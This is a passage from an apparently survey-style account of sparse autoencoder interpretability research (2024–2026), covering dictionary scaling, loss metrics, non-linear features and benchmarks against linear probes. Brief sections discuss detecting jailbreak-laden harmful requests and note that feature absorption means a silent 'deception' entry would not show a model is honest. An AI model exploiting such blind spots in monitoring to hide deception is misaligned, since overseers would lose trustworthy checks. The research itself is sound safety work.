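But the dictionaries were incomplete. Claude could name every London borough, yet the team found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own entry depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would get its own entry only if the dictionary had about a billion working entries. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million, since 65% of its 34 million entries never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.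 Several broader entries can still together identify a concept that has no entry of its own. For example, an entry for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York state can together identify New York City.

Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full list of Claude's features. Finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had, and they considered this impractical. Sharkey and colleagues had raised the same possibility in 2022.

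Cost is arguably an engineering problem, but Templeton and colleagues also listed what they called "deeply fundamental challenges that require novel research to address":

- **No direct measure of success.** The autoencoder's training rewards accurate copies and few active entries. Neither is the same as being interpretable or matching the model's own features, and nobody knew the right balance between them.
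- **Features spread over several layers.** A model may compute one feature partly in one layer and partly in the next, and a dictionary for a single layer then sees only some of it.
- **Superposition outside the activations.** Attention heads may share features among themselves. Overlapping directions may also create weights between features that have no real function, which would make circuits hard to read.

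"Scaling Monosemanticity" said that extracting features from superposition would not be enough for the broader program to succeed. Even a complete dictionary would leave researchers with a vast number of features and connections to understand. The paper also noted that the theory of features and superposition had not been tested very much, and that some features might not be single directions. This was much more cautious than the announcement of the previous October, even though the scaling had worked.

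### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

Two weeks later, OpenAI showed that the method also worked on its largest model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on GPT-4's residual stream, using 40 billion tokens of text.

They replaced the sparsity penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the encoder's k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The loss then needs only the reconstruction error. This removes the cause of shrinkage and lets researchers choose directly how many entries are active. In the two-neuron example, setting k to 1 would keep the "car" entry at its full strength of 2. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of active entries, whether its meaning is simple or complicated.

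The team also greatly reduced the number of dead entries, meaning those that never activate. Up to 90% of entries were dead in their tests without countermeasures, but only 7% were dead in the largest dictionary, which was trained with two changes to the process. Anthropic's announcement had predicted this kind of engineering success. Reconstruction error fell along smooth curves as dictionaries grew, although a larger language model needed a larger dictionary to reach the same error.

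It was less clear that the entries had become easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues reported that many activations of their GPT-4 entries did not yet fit a single meaning, although they thought better techniques and larger dictionaries might overcome this. They also criticised the standard automated scores for rewarding descriptions that are too broad. For example, one unit responds at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scores well because it covers every case in which the unit activates, even though it also covers many in which the unit does not. The problem gets worse in large dictionaries, whose entries are more specific and activate more rarely.

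### Measuring the missing part as lost computing power

A dictionary can contain many convincing entries and still leave out much of what a model does. To check, researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction while the model runs, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. If the dictionary captured everything that later layers need, the predictions would stay the same.

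Replacing a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them always made the model perform worse. When Cunningham and colleagues did this in one layer of the smaller Pythia model, its perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This is a large loss, since perplexity can be thought of as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.

Many papers instead reported the share of the loss that a dictionary "recovers":

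share recovered = 1 − (L_copy − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

Here L_model is the original model's loss, L_copy is the loss with the copy inserted, and L_zero is the loss with the activations set to zero. Bricken and colleagues reported 79% on this measure for their main dictionary and 94.5% for their largest, which had 32 times as many entries. They advised readers to be sceptical of these figures, partly because each further gain might require many more features.

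The measure overstates a dictionary's quality even more for the residual stream, because setting the residual stream to zero destroys nearly everything the model has computed, while setting an MLP layer to zero removes only one part of the network. Suppose the original loss is 2, the loss with the copy is 3, and the loss with the residual stream at zero is 13. The dictionary then recovers 91%, although a rise from 2 to 3 would ruin a good language model. One critic pointed out that on this measure GPT-2 would probably recover about 90% of GPT-4's performance.

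Gao and colleagues proposed a more demanding measure, the computing power needed to train an ordinary language model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the autoencoder's copy of its activations inserted. This was 10% of what OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-4. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the older measure.

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued that the field should adopt this kind of comparison, mainly because equal changes in loss are not equally important. Going from 5.0 to 4.5 is easy for a language model, but going from 2.0 to 1.5 requires far more computing power and presumably many more features. A dictionary could therefore miss most of a model's features while raising the loss only slightly. The GPT-4 dictionary was the best result he knew of, and he guessed that most others reduced performance to that of a model trained with only 1% to 10% of the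 original compute. These figures are for a copy inserted at one layer. Tracing a circuit through several layers would require several copies, and their errors could add up.

Other researchers mostly accepted the criticism but disagreed about what followed from it. Some replied that the conversion is difficult in practice, because it requires knowing how loss falls with computing power for that type of model. One thought that sparse autoencoders could be useful despite a large drop in performance, and that researchers should judge them by how much they help with specific tasks. Another wanted to weigh accuracy against how well people can explain the entries. Bushnaq agreed that accuracy alone proves little, since the neurons give a perfect copy of the activations without explaining anything. He also suggested that researchers talk to a model with the autoencoder's copy inserted to see how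 it had become worse.

The 10% figure refers to training compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute. The figure does not mean that the dictionary contains a tenth of GPT-4's features or that GPT-4 becomes a tenth as capable. It is still a serious problem for the aim that Elhage and colleagues set in 2022, which was to list every feature so as to rule out dangerous behaviour, because the features left out could include the mechanism behind such behaviour. It is less of a problem for someone who only wants to find and adjust a known concept, as the experiments with Claude showed.

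If the gap consists of rare features, such as the absent London boroughs, larger dictionaries and more data should close it. But Gao and colleagues found that their curves fitted much better if they assumed that some error would remain however large the dictionary became. They suggested that the activations might contain random noise or other kinds of structure that a sum of a few directions does not capture well.

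## The objection that features are not single directions (2024–2026)

Sparse autoencoders rely on the linear representation hypothesis. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers found features that do not fit it, and some argued that no dictionary of directions, however large, could fully describe a model.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis combines three claims:

- Each feature i is a single number cᵢ(x) for each input x, such as how strongly an elephant is present.
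- Projecting the activations a(x) onto a fixed direction fᵢ recovers that number: cᵢ(x) ≈ fᵢ · a(x).
- The activations are the sum of all the features along their directions: a(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ(x) fᵢ.

The claim about sums does not follow from the other two, though researchers often assume it does. Lucius Bushnaq, who had argued for judging dictionaries by lost computing power, showed this with an imaginary language model. The model stores a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space whose dimensions correspond to attributes such as size and furriness. Both "elephant" and "large" are directions in this space. Circuits that store facts about elephants read the elephant direction, while circuits that deal with size, whether of animals, houses or economies, read the size direction.

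A version with two attributes shows the problem. Let "large" be the direction (1, 0), "grey" the direction (0, 1), and "elephant" an equal mixture of them, (0.71, 0.71). When an elephant is present, projection gives 1 for "elephant" and 0.71 for each attribute, the values the circuits need. But adding the three directions, each scaled by its projection, gives (1.41, 1.41), twice the real activations.

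A dictionary therefore has to leave something out. If it lists only the animals, a circuit that reads size appears to have a thousand small connections. If it lists only the attributes, a circuit about elephants appears to have fifty connections. If it lists both at half strength, every circuit looks complicated.

Some readers replied that this model has no concept of an elephant beyond its attributes, so the attributes are its real features. Bushnaq answered that circuits about elephants would still be very hard to recognize in a diagram made of attributes. He also thought the problem would remain even if the animals had some extra dimensions of their own. He guessed that language models often work this way, but his example is a thought experiment, so it does not show how often they do.

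### Days of the week in a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) challenged the claim that each feature is a single number. To distinguish a truly two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features, they called a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or parts that never occur together, as dog breeds might.

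They then grouped the entries of GPT-2 dictionaries by the similarity of their directions and scored 1,000 groups on how hard they were to split. Three groups formed circles, with the days of the week (ranked 9th), the months (28th) and the years of the twentieth century (15th) each in order.

A circle is a natural way to store days because counting days is arithmetic modulo 7, in which only the remainder after dividing by 7 matters. If the days run from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, day α sits at the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)). Moving forward β days turns this point through β sevenths of a full circle, and its new horizontal coordinate is

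cos(2π(α + β)/7) = cos(2πα/7) cos(2πβ/7) − sin(2πα/7) sin(2πβ/7)

For example, if Monday is 0, five days after Friday is 4 + 5 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, or Wednesday. On the circle, Friday is at 206° and five days add 257°. The total of 463° is equivalent to 103°, which is Wednesday's position. Calculating the new position requires both of Friday's coordinates, so a single direction is not enough.

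To find out whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day is two days from Monday.

| Model | Correct answers, days (of 49) | Correct answers, months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

In Llama and Mistral, the researchers moved the representation of the day in the question to another day's point on the circle, and replaced the rest of the activations at that word with their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations with those from a question about the other day. When they tried other points in the plane of the circle, Mistral's answer depended mostly on the angle. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it could not calculate with them.

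Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles were the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Their interventions show that the circle carries information about which day is in the question, but they don't show that the model finds the answer by rotating the circle.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, uses a different method. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from a question about months into a sum, it tended to output the question's total, so questions with totals of 3 and 15 gave different numbers although both mean March. This worked in over 60% of examples, if answers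 that were too high by exactly 100 count as successes.

The addition takes place around layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the resulting day or month until layers 22 to 25. They found circles in the addition itself, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 that suit decimal numbers, and 28 neurons that help compute them. Changing the position on these circles changed the model's answers, although the researchers had to make the change ten times larger than normal values. Llama therefore does seem to use two-dimensional features for this arithmetic, but not the circles of days or months that the calendar suggests.

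These features contradict less of the hypothesis than the debate first implied. An earlier version of the 2024 paper was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. After discussion with other researchers, Engels and colleagues explained that the circles are linear in that each lies in a flat plane within the activation space. Projecting activations onto that plane recovers the circle, and a model can add the circle to other features. They also said it was unclear why they had not found more interpretable features of this kind.

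### Order stored as size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a case in which projection itself fails. They trained gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a single list of numbers called its state. Each network had to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and repeat them in order.

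The smallest networks gave each symbol one direction and recorded its place in the sequence by the size of the arrow. With sizes of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, for example, the sequence b, d, a becomes

state = 1 × b + 0.1 × d + 0.01 × a

The network outputs b because b's component is by far the largest. It then receives b as its next input and subtracts that component, which leaves d's as the largest. Csordás and colleagues called this an onion representation because the network removes one layer at a time. Projecting onto the direction for d gives 0.1 if d is second and 0.11 if d is both second and third. The state is still a sum of directions, but no direction separately indicates whether d is third.

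They tested three explanations by changing the stored sequence as each one prescribed and checking whether the network then repeated the changed sequence.

| Size of state | Separate linear space for each position | Separate linear space for each pair of neighbours | Position as size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
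| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The last column is not conclusive by itself, because changing sizes also worked in large networks that had a separate space for each position. The evidence for the onion is stronger in small networks because both linear explanations failed there. Classifiers that decoded the whole sequence at once from a small network's state also did badly, while one that removed the symbols in turn was almost perfectly accurate.

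Csordás and colleagues quoted a warning from Olah that if representations were not linear in a fairly broad sense, it would be "back to the drawing board" for a huge number of questions. Their result does not justify that conclusion for language models. An onion representation only suits a list that the network recalls in order, and the networks used linear spaces when they had enough capacity. They suggested that language models might be similarly constrained, since these models store an enormous number of features in a comparatively small residual stream, but they did not test any transformers.

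### The argument against a complete catalogue

Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, made a more general objection in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He accepted the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent some things as directions. He doubted the strong version, that they represent everything this way, and the further assumption that each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. He called the strong version and this assumption together the strong feature hypothesis. If it were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model, and researchers could make the model safe by checking every entry, as Elhage and colleagues had hoped.

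He argues that some useful variables have no meaning outside the calculation they belong to. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Someone who examined only the inputs that activate the counter would struggle to label it.

Smith also argued, borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system can know something without representing it anywhere in particular. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because it searched through many continuations and the preferred move did better on average. The program must represent its choice somewhere, but it might not represent the reason anywhere. Smith also pointed to a regress. If a player chooses a move by consulting a mental picture of the board, something must still choose the move on the mental board. Eventually the explanation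 has to be a process rather than another picture.

A commenter asked what experiment could show whether the strong hypothesis is false or is true but involves features people cannot understand. Smith replied that researchers could look for a structure that has a clear function but does not fit the model of single directions, such as the circles found by Engels and colleagues. Another commenter argued that directions are likely wherever a model has to combine information and make decisions based on it. Smith thought this was a question for experiments.

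The chess example shows that reasons can be missing from a catalogue of features, but AlphaZero's designers built its search into the program. Smith said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. His argument is most convincing as a warning against treating the absence of a feature as a guarantee. If the strong hypothesis is false, failing to find a feature for deception would prove little, though finding one would still be useful. In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and replaced "could be" with "is" in the title. He still considered sparse autoencoders useful for exploring a model.

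### Features of the activations and features of the model

In early 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argued in *activation space interpretability may be doomed* that studying each layer's activations in isolation tends to reveal features of the activations rather than features of the model, by which they meant the variables the model uses in its calculations. They gave four reasons why the two kinds of features might differ.

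The activations may contain patterns from the data that the model does not use. Suppose every input is a pair of numbers that lies on a complicated curve, but the model treats the two numbers as unrelated. A dictionary would describe the curve in detail, even though the curve plays no part in the model's computation.

A dictionary may also divide a real pattern in the wrong places. An autoencoder might split a curve into 500 short segments when the model uses 100 and divides the most important parts especially finely.

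Training an autoencoder to keep few entries active can also produce the wrong units. For example, a model might represent blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers might read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with four entries will learn one for each combination, because then only one entry has to be active at a time. Entries for the two colours and two shapes would match the model better, but two would always have to be active.

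Finally, calculations can leave by-products in a layer's activations. For example, a layer might use ten neurons to approximate x², while the next layer uses only one weighted combination of them. The ten neurons' activations also contain other directions that later layers don't use, and the activations alone don't show which direction matters. In a large layer with many overlapping calculations of this kind, the by-products could even look meaningful.

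Several readers thought these problems were real but did not justify the title. Researchers can change a feature and see whether the output changes, which helps separate patterns the model uses from patterns it ignores. One reader argued that knowing which concepts a model represents would already be an enormous achievement, even without knowing whether it treats "red square" as one concept or two. Researchers could work out the effects of "red" from those of "red square" and "red circle".

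Bushnaq replied that this defence applied equally well to a list of neurons, since the model's features are combinations of them. Anyone who uses later layers to correct a dictionary has also accepted the main point, that activations from one layer are not enough. The Apollo researchers agreed that they had no conclusive argument, which is why they put "may be" in the title. The x² example supports their modest claim better than it supports the title. A reader who tried the example found that the important direction could be recovered from gradients, which measure how later quantities respond to small changes in the activations. The missing information was therefore available outside the activations.

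### Curves and surfaces as features

In response to these objections, some researchers kept studying activations but looked for shapes, called manifolds, instead of separate directions. Manifolds here are curves and surfaces with few dimensions inside a space with many more.

The most detailed example comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, in which Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, although it receives tokens rather than an image of the page. They found that the model adds up token lengths and represents the running character counts as positions on curves. Attention heads then "twist" these curves to estimate the distance to the end of the line.

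Families of dictionary entries divide the curve into sections, much as place cells in an animal's brain each respond to one part of its surroundings. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find the pieces of a curved feature, but someone has to notice that they belong together. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open models, found similar entries, but automatically written labels often missed their role in counting.

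Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, turned this idea into a general theory. Most of them worked at the interpretability company Goodfire. In their model of representation, the activations are still a sum, but each term is a point on a curve or surface:

a(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is a position on the i-th shape, and fᵢ places that shape in activation space. If every shape is a straight line from the origin, this becomes the ordinary linear representation hypothesis.

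An autoencoder can describe such a shape in two ways. For the circle of weekdays, it could combine four entries that point up, down, left and right to reach any position, or it could use seven entries, one for each day. The sparsity penalty favours the seven, because each day then needs only one active entry. Bhalla and colleagues call this second arrangement tiling. They found that real autoencoders often produce a mixture of the two, with many redundant entries. In tests on synthetic data, they could recover the shapes afterwards by grouping entries that tended to activate together or to exclude each other.

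They argued that this explains several known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. Two training runs might divide the same curve in different places and so produce different dictionaries. Changing a single entry might push the activations off the curve, where the model behaves unpredictably. A label for one small section might make little sense without the others. These explanations are plausible, but they apply only to concepts that have a curved shape, and it is unclear what share of a model's features have one. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledged that the word "manifold" was "partly hope".

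Later work gave reason for caution even about the best-known shape, the circle for the days of the week. A smooth circle through seven points suggests that the positions between Monday and Tuesday mean something. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Moving the activations steadily around the circle in an early layer changed the model's behaviour in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. An earlier 2026 study had reported smooth changes, but its researchers had intervened close to the output, where the activations translate more directly into predictions.

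Gupta and colleagues also looked for anything that might occupy the gaps between days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the representation towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts, but for clock times they were at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused similarly small shifts. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of equal size in another direction moved it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved the activations towards the centre of the circle and did not fill the gaps either.

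Seven separate dictionary entries may describe weekdays fairly well, although they would not reveal the order of the days. The same may not be true of colour or the number of characters in a line, which take many more values. Gupta and colleagues studied only weekdays, and pointed out that a concept with seven possible values is especially likely to look discrete.

### Splitting the weights instead

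The other response was to start from a model's weights instead of its activations. The Apollo researchers argued that the weights contain everything a model does, so it should be possible to divide them into simple mechanisms and then see which directions each mechanism reads and writes. In Bushnaq's example, this would reveal both the circuits that read "elephant" and those that read "large", without forcing them to share one dictionary.

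*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It tries to split a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few pieces as possible needed for any one input and each piece as simple as possible. Earlier researchers had used standard matrix factorizations, which can meet the first condition but do not aim for the other two.

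The small network that stores cars, cats and dogs as three directions 120° apart shows what a successful decomposition would look like. Six weights feed into its two hidden values, two weights for each concept. They can be split into three pieces, each of which keeps one concept's weights and sets the other four to zero. The pieces add up to the original weights, and for a picture that contains only a car, the car piece alone gives the same result as the whole network. Superposition does not prevent the split, since there are three pieces but only two hidden dimensions.

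Nobody knows the pieces in advance, so an optimization process has to find them. The 2025 method uses attributions, which estimate how much each piece contributes to the output. Later versions remove pieces (ablation) and check whether the output changes. The main difficulty is scale, because a network has far more weights than activations.

These methods have so far progressed from toy networks to a first language model. One ablation-based version identified the induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy version of the induction task. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) then applied parameter decomposition to a language model. The paper treats pieces that meet all the conditions as strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms. That is reasonable in a toy network whose mechanisms are known, but in a language model, meeting the conditions does not rule out another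 equally good decomposition. Reading the weights also still requires knowing what the inputs mean. One critic of the Apollo essay pointed out that weights separating A from B could be safe or dangerous depending on what A and B are.

### What non-linearity did and did not block

The claim that every feature is a single number is false for at least some language models, because the decimal circles in Llama and the counting curve in Claude both need more than one dimension. Researchers quickly got around this obstacle. They studied the curve directly to trace how Claude counts characters, and sparse autoencoders had already helped to find several of these shapes.

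Representations that cannot be read by projection would be a much greater threat, but the clear example comes from small recurrent networks with limited capacity, trained on a task that suits the onion representation. The evidence up to late 2026 does not show that such representations hinder the understanding of language models.

The doubt about a single dictionary is more serious. It applies even when features are ordinary directions rather than curves, as in the examples of Bushnaq's elephant and the coloured shapes. If different circuits divide the same activations differently, a perfect list of directions for each layer would still misrepresent how the model works. The obstacle remains for researchers who want to explain a model completely with sparse autoencoders alone. It matters much less to someone who wants to detect or change one known concept. Decomposing the weights might remove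 it, if that method works on large models.

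## Tests of sparse autoencoders against simpler methods (2024–2025)

Detecting or changing one known concept should be an easy use for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), since it does not require a complete dictionary, but simpler methods can also do this. Researchers can detect a concept with a linear probe, a classifier that learns one direction from labelled examples, and can change what a model writes by changing the prompt. Before 2025, few studies compared SAEs carefully with such methods. Most evaluated SAEs by reconstruction error or by how well a language model could describe the dictionary entries.

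### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of methods for detecting harmful requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect these requests even when they contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around the model's refusals. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

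The team expected SAEs to do well on these unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A classifier restricted to a few dictionary entries should be less able to use such differences.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single dictionary entry separated even the training examples well. Classifiers using about 20 entries did, but they scored distinctly lower than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

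Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction of the activations left out information that helped the original probe generalize. When the team trained linear probes on the reconstruction instead of the original activations, performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues were cautious about generalizing from one task. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If it isn't, even a perfect dictionary might not beat a probe. They did not think this result alone justified changing their plans, but together with other negative findings it led them to give SAE research a lower priority.

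### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE classifiers on 113 tasks to reduce the risk of an unlucky choice of task. Each task was a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the most important ones on Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE classifiers used the 16 or 128 entries whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

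Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the available methods improved results. Training many SAE classifiers and reporting the best one would produce some wins by luck, so they chose a method for each task using validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE classifiers slightly lowered average performance.

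SAEs gave no meaningful average advantage when training data were scarce, imbalanced or mislabeled. The researchers tried training sets with as few as two examples, classes as unequal as 5% and 95%, and wrong labels on up to half of the examples. SAEs also often did worse than logistic regression when the test examples differed systematically from the training examples. For instance, one dictionary entry detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99 but scored only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

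The study also showed that a weak comparison can make SAEs look better. An Anthropic team had reported in 2024 that SAE classifiers slightly outperformed probes on one dataset, using each entry's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token, SAEs beat the simpler classifiers on 2.2% of datasets. Using the highest activation across the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the simpler classifiers could also use the whole text.

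In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, the two lead researchers acknowledged that some future form of SAE might be useful even if current ones were not. They had also written in the paper that a model's true features might give a classifier only a mild advantage. The results are therefore strong evidence about how useful current SAEs are for classification, but weaker evidence about whether their entries correspond to real features.

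### Steering towards 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford (2025) tested detecting a concept and controlling it as separate tasks, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the published labels of an SAE's entries, so the SAE should have had an entry for every concept. A language model then wrote texts with and without each concept. Some of the texts without it used a related word in a different sense.

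One of the simplest competitors was the difference in means:

w = (average activations on texts with the concept) − (average activations on texts without it)

Projecting activations onto w detects the concept, and adding a multiple of w while the model writes steers it towards the concept. A language model gave each steered response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept (c), following the user's instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score was their harmonic mean, 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or zero if any of the three was zero.

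The table gives averages over the four layers. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, a method from the same paper, trains one direction for both tasks.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
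| SAE entry, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without looking inside the model | 0.914 | Not applicable |

Most of the SAE's failure at detection came from the labels on its features. When Wu and colleagues instead used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the SAE's AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, only slightly better than counting words.

Better feature selection did not improve the SAE's steering. Prompting beat the SAE, but it had an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. The difference in means also beat the SAE without that advantage, though both it and the SAE scored low.

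Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*. They matched dictionary entries to the topic tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and kept the best matches. With tags from several of the forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these entries worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still less well than prompting.

This shows that AxBench underestimated what well-chosen SAE entries can do. But Jørgensen and Hansen selected topics that had a good entry in the dictionary, so their result does not help a user whose concept lacks one. They also described steering with SAE entries as "controlled damage" to the model, and thought it more useful for checking labels than for products.

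### Entries that miss obvious cases

An entry can be a bad detector even if its label is good. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined an entry in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that seemed to respond to words beginning with S. It did not activate on "short", although the model could name the word's first letter and a linear probe could read that letter from the activations. A different entry, for the word "short", activated instead.

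Chanin and colleagues called this feature absorption and traced it to the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions s and t, each of length 1, so that the word "short" produces the activations s + t. An autoencoder can copy these activations perfectly in two ways:

| Arrangement | Entries active on "short" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate entries for s and t | Two, each at strength 1 | 2λ |
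| One entry pointing along s + t | One, at strength 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Training favours using fewer active entries, so the entry for "starts with S" comes to mean "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'". The same pressure exists whenever one feature appears only in the presence of a more general one. In an experiment with four invented features, an autoencoder recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but showed absorption when the researchers made one feature appear only alongside another.

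They also confirmed that the "short" entry in Gemma carried the missing information. Zeroing it affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other entry. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the entry, zeroing the entry no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. This is a serious problem for safety monitoring. An entry that appears to track deception could have unnoticed exceptions, so if it doesn't activate, that would not show that deception is absent.

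Ordinary feature splitting, in which a broad entry divides into narrower ones, does less harm. For example, one Gemma dictionary has separate entries for words beginning with "l" and "L", and a researcher who finds both can combine them. Absorption may also be partly fixable. Smith and colleagues thought that Matryoshka SAEs, a late-2024 design that changes the training objective, had made substantial progress on it.

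### No single correct dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether finding the right dictionary size could give researchers a definitive list of features. Such a list would have to be complete, and its entries would have to be indivisible. They ran their tests mainly on GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries.

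To test completeness, they inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. This makes the copy of the activations more accurate if the entry adds new information, and less accurate if it repeats information already there. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Such entries, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", tended to improve the copy. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing information, rather than just describing the same things more broadly.

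Larger dictionaries had the opposite fault. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary with 49,152 entries, and it rebuilt each direction using four simpler ones on average. The parts of the Albert Einstein entry included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

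The evidence for incompleteness is stronger than the evidence for divisibility. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions, so much of the Einstein entry may be specific to Einstein. The model might also use "Einstein" as a single unit even though its direction resembles those for "scientist" and "Germany". Still, no dictionary size produced a list that looked definitive. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether such a list exists, and advised researchers to choose whatever size suited their task.

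### Good scores from untrained networks

Researchers had no definitive list to compare an SAE's entries with, so they had relied heavily on automated descriptions of the entries. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether high scores for these descriptions showed that an SAE had found something the network had learned. They replaced the weights of Pythia models of various sizes with random numbers and trained SAEs on the randomized models. A language model described a sample of 100 entries from each SAE, and the researchers measured how well it could use the descriptions to recognize the words that activated each entry.

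In many settings, the scores for random and trained networks were similar, especially in the larger models. In a control where a trained network received random noise instead of consistent representations of words, the scores fell to about the level of guessing.

A likely reason is that text has a structure that random networks preserve. If a network passes on information about which word it received, an SAE can learn an entry for that word, and the entry will be easy to describe. Heap and colleagues only speculated that this was the reason, but another of their measurements fits it. In trained networks, but not in random ones, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests more abstract features.

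Trained networks therefore yield different features, but the usual scores do not reflect the difference. The paper's original title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested a broader conclusion. The result is compatible with the earlier check by Bricken and colleagues, who found a clear difference after shuffling the weights of a one-layer network. Heap and colleagues likewise found a larger gap in the smallest models.

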